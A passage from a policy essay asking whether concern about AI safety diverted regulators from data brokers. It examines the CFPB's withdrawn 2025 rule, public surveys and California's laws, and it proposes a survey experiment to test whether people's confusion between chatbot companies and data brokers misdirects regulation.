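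The experiment is also limited as evidence about data, because privacy was not among the harms that people found most pressing, which were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Most US adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues did expect AI to make their personal information less secure. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether people rank privacy above or below job losses. Neither gives evidence that the public has forgotten present harms.

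### The withdrawn rule on data brokers

If AI had drawn regulators' attention away from the data trade, the damage might show up at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed to treat many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes credit bureaus. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

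The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs these agencies, covers companies that assemble information about people and sell it for decisions such as those on credit, insurance or jobs. The information can concern creditworthiness, but also character, reputation or way of life. *What States Can Do to Regulate Data Brokers*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains what the CFPB wanted to change. A broker would have fallen under the act if a buyer used its data for one of these decisions, whatever purpose the buyer had given. Data on credit history, credit scores, debt payments and income level would generally have been covered regardless of use.

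A broker covered by the rule could have sold this data only for purposes listed in the act, which exclude marketing. It would have had to let people see their files, investigate their complaints about errors and follow reasonable procedures to keep the data accurate. A lender that turned someone down because of the data would have had to tell them. The rule would have done less about clinic visits, because location data isn't one of the four kinds. It would mainly have mattered if, say, an insurer used a record of visits to decide whether to cover someone.

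In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the CFPB said it was withdrawing the proposed rule because its policy objectives had changed, it was revising its interpretation of the act, and commenters had questioned its authority to issue the rule. The notice doesn't mention AI. CDIA (2025), the data industry's trade association, said that the proposal did not match the plain text of the act. The privacy group EPIC (2025) condemned the withdrawal and warned of harms such as fraud and danger to survivors of domestic violence. The CFPB's former director, Rohit Chopra, had defended the rule as a protection against spying and crime, according to The Hill's *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers* (2025).

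A regulator would be unlikely to admit in an official notice that chatbots had drawn its attention away from data brokers. But a simpler explanation is that a new administration wanted less regulation, and its AI Action Plan soon took the same approach to AI companies. If AI safety had taken attention from data brokers, safety rules should have gained ground while broker rules lost it, but in Washington in 2025 both lost ground.

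Concern about AI may even have helped the campaign against data brokers. The National Consumer Law Center opens its guide by warning that AI has "supercharged" brokers' abuses, and urges states to replace the lost federal rule. About half the states have their own credit reporting laws, and some could extend them to brokers without waiting for Congress.

### Different priorities and mistaken ones

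California's legislature has regulated both industries, which also fits poorly with the idea that one subject crowds out the other. In 2026 the state had a working deletion platform for data brokers, a new duty for brokers to report sales to AI developers, a law on training data and a law on catastrophic risks. When Newsom vetoed the earlier safety bill in 2024, he worried that it would burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He may have been wrong, but his stated reasons don't suggest that he thought of AI developers as data brokers.

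Counting AI bills by subject would be of limited help in judging whether confusing the two industries misdirects regulation. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban ads to minors in chatbots, could count as a bill about children, privacy, advertising or AI. One bill that passes may also matter more than a hundred that die in committee. Even a perfect count would show only which subjects legislators prioritise, not why. They might favour deepfake bills because voters understand deepfakes, or avoid data broker bills because brokers lobby well.

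People do confuse the two industries. Some Reddit users believed that ChatGPT's privacy policy allowed OpenAI to sell their data, and the press has confused OpenAI's own marketing with the ads it sells. Such a mistake could lead to a bad law. Someone who believes that chatbot companies sell chats to brokers might be satisfied with the health and location bill now before Congress, which would ban those sales but let a developer train on health chats and use them to choose ads. But the bill's sponsors have said nothing that shows they made this mistake, and they may simply have set out to regulate brokers.

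There is evidence that people confuse the two industries, and that governments have at various times neglected both data brokers and frontier models. But the surveys, the CFPB's notice and California's laws do not show whether the confusion caused either kind of neglect.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the confusion misdirects regulation. They could tell half of a survey sample what OpenAI does and doesn't pass on to other companies, then ask everyone to divide a regulator's budget between data brokers, chatbot privacy and tests for dangerous abilities. If the informed half divided the money differently, the confusion would affect at least voters' priorities. Legislators would be harder to test, but researchers could read staff memos, committee transcripts and bills' drafting histories, which sometimes record why a definition changed. They could look for cases such as a sponsor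 dropping a rule on using chats because a ban on selling them seemed to cover it.
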